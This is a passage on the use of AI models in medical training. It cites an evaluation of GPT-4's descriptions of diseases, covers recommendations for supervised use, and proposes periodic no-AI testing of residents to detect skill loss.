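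AI explanations may also teach trainees mistakes. Sánchez cites an evaluation of GPT-4's descriptions of how 184 diseases typically present. Clinical experts judged 56.0% sufficient for teaching, 28.3% partly deficient and 15.8% inadequate. Newer models probably do better, but a student can't easily tell which descriptions fall short.

Virginia Tech Carilion recommends that students master clinical reasoning and evidence synthesis without AI before using it. This is a reasonable precaution in courses, where teachers control the assignments, but it is much harder to enforce among residents, who can open a free tool on their phones. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* makes the more practical recommendation that trainees use language models under supervision and learn to verify claims against guidelines and primary literature.

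A training programme could find out whether its residents are acquiring the skill by testing them without AI. Every six months, each resident might answer ten clinical questions using journals, guidelines and drug labels but no AI tool. Sánchez proposes evaluating audits of this kind as a safety measure. If scores rise more slowly than they did in earlier years, the programme has reason to worry. Programmes without earlier scores could start testing now to establish a baseline for later classes.
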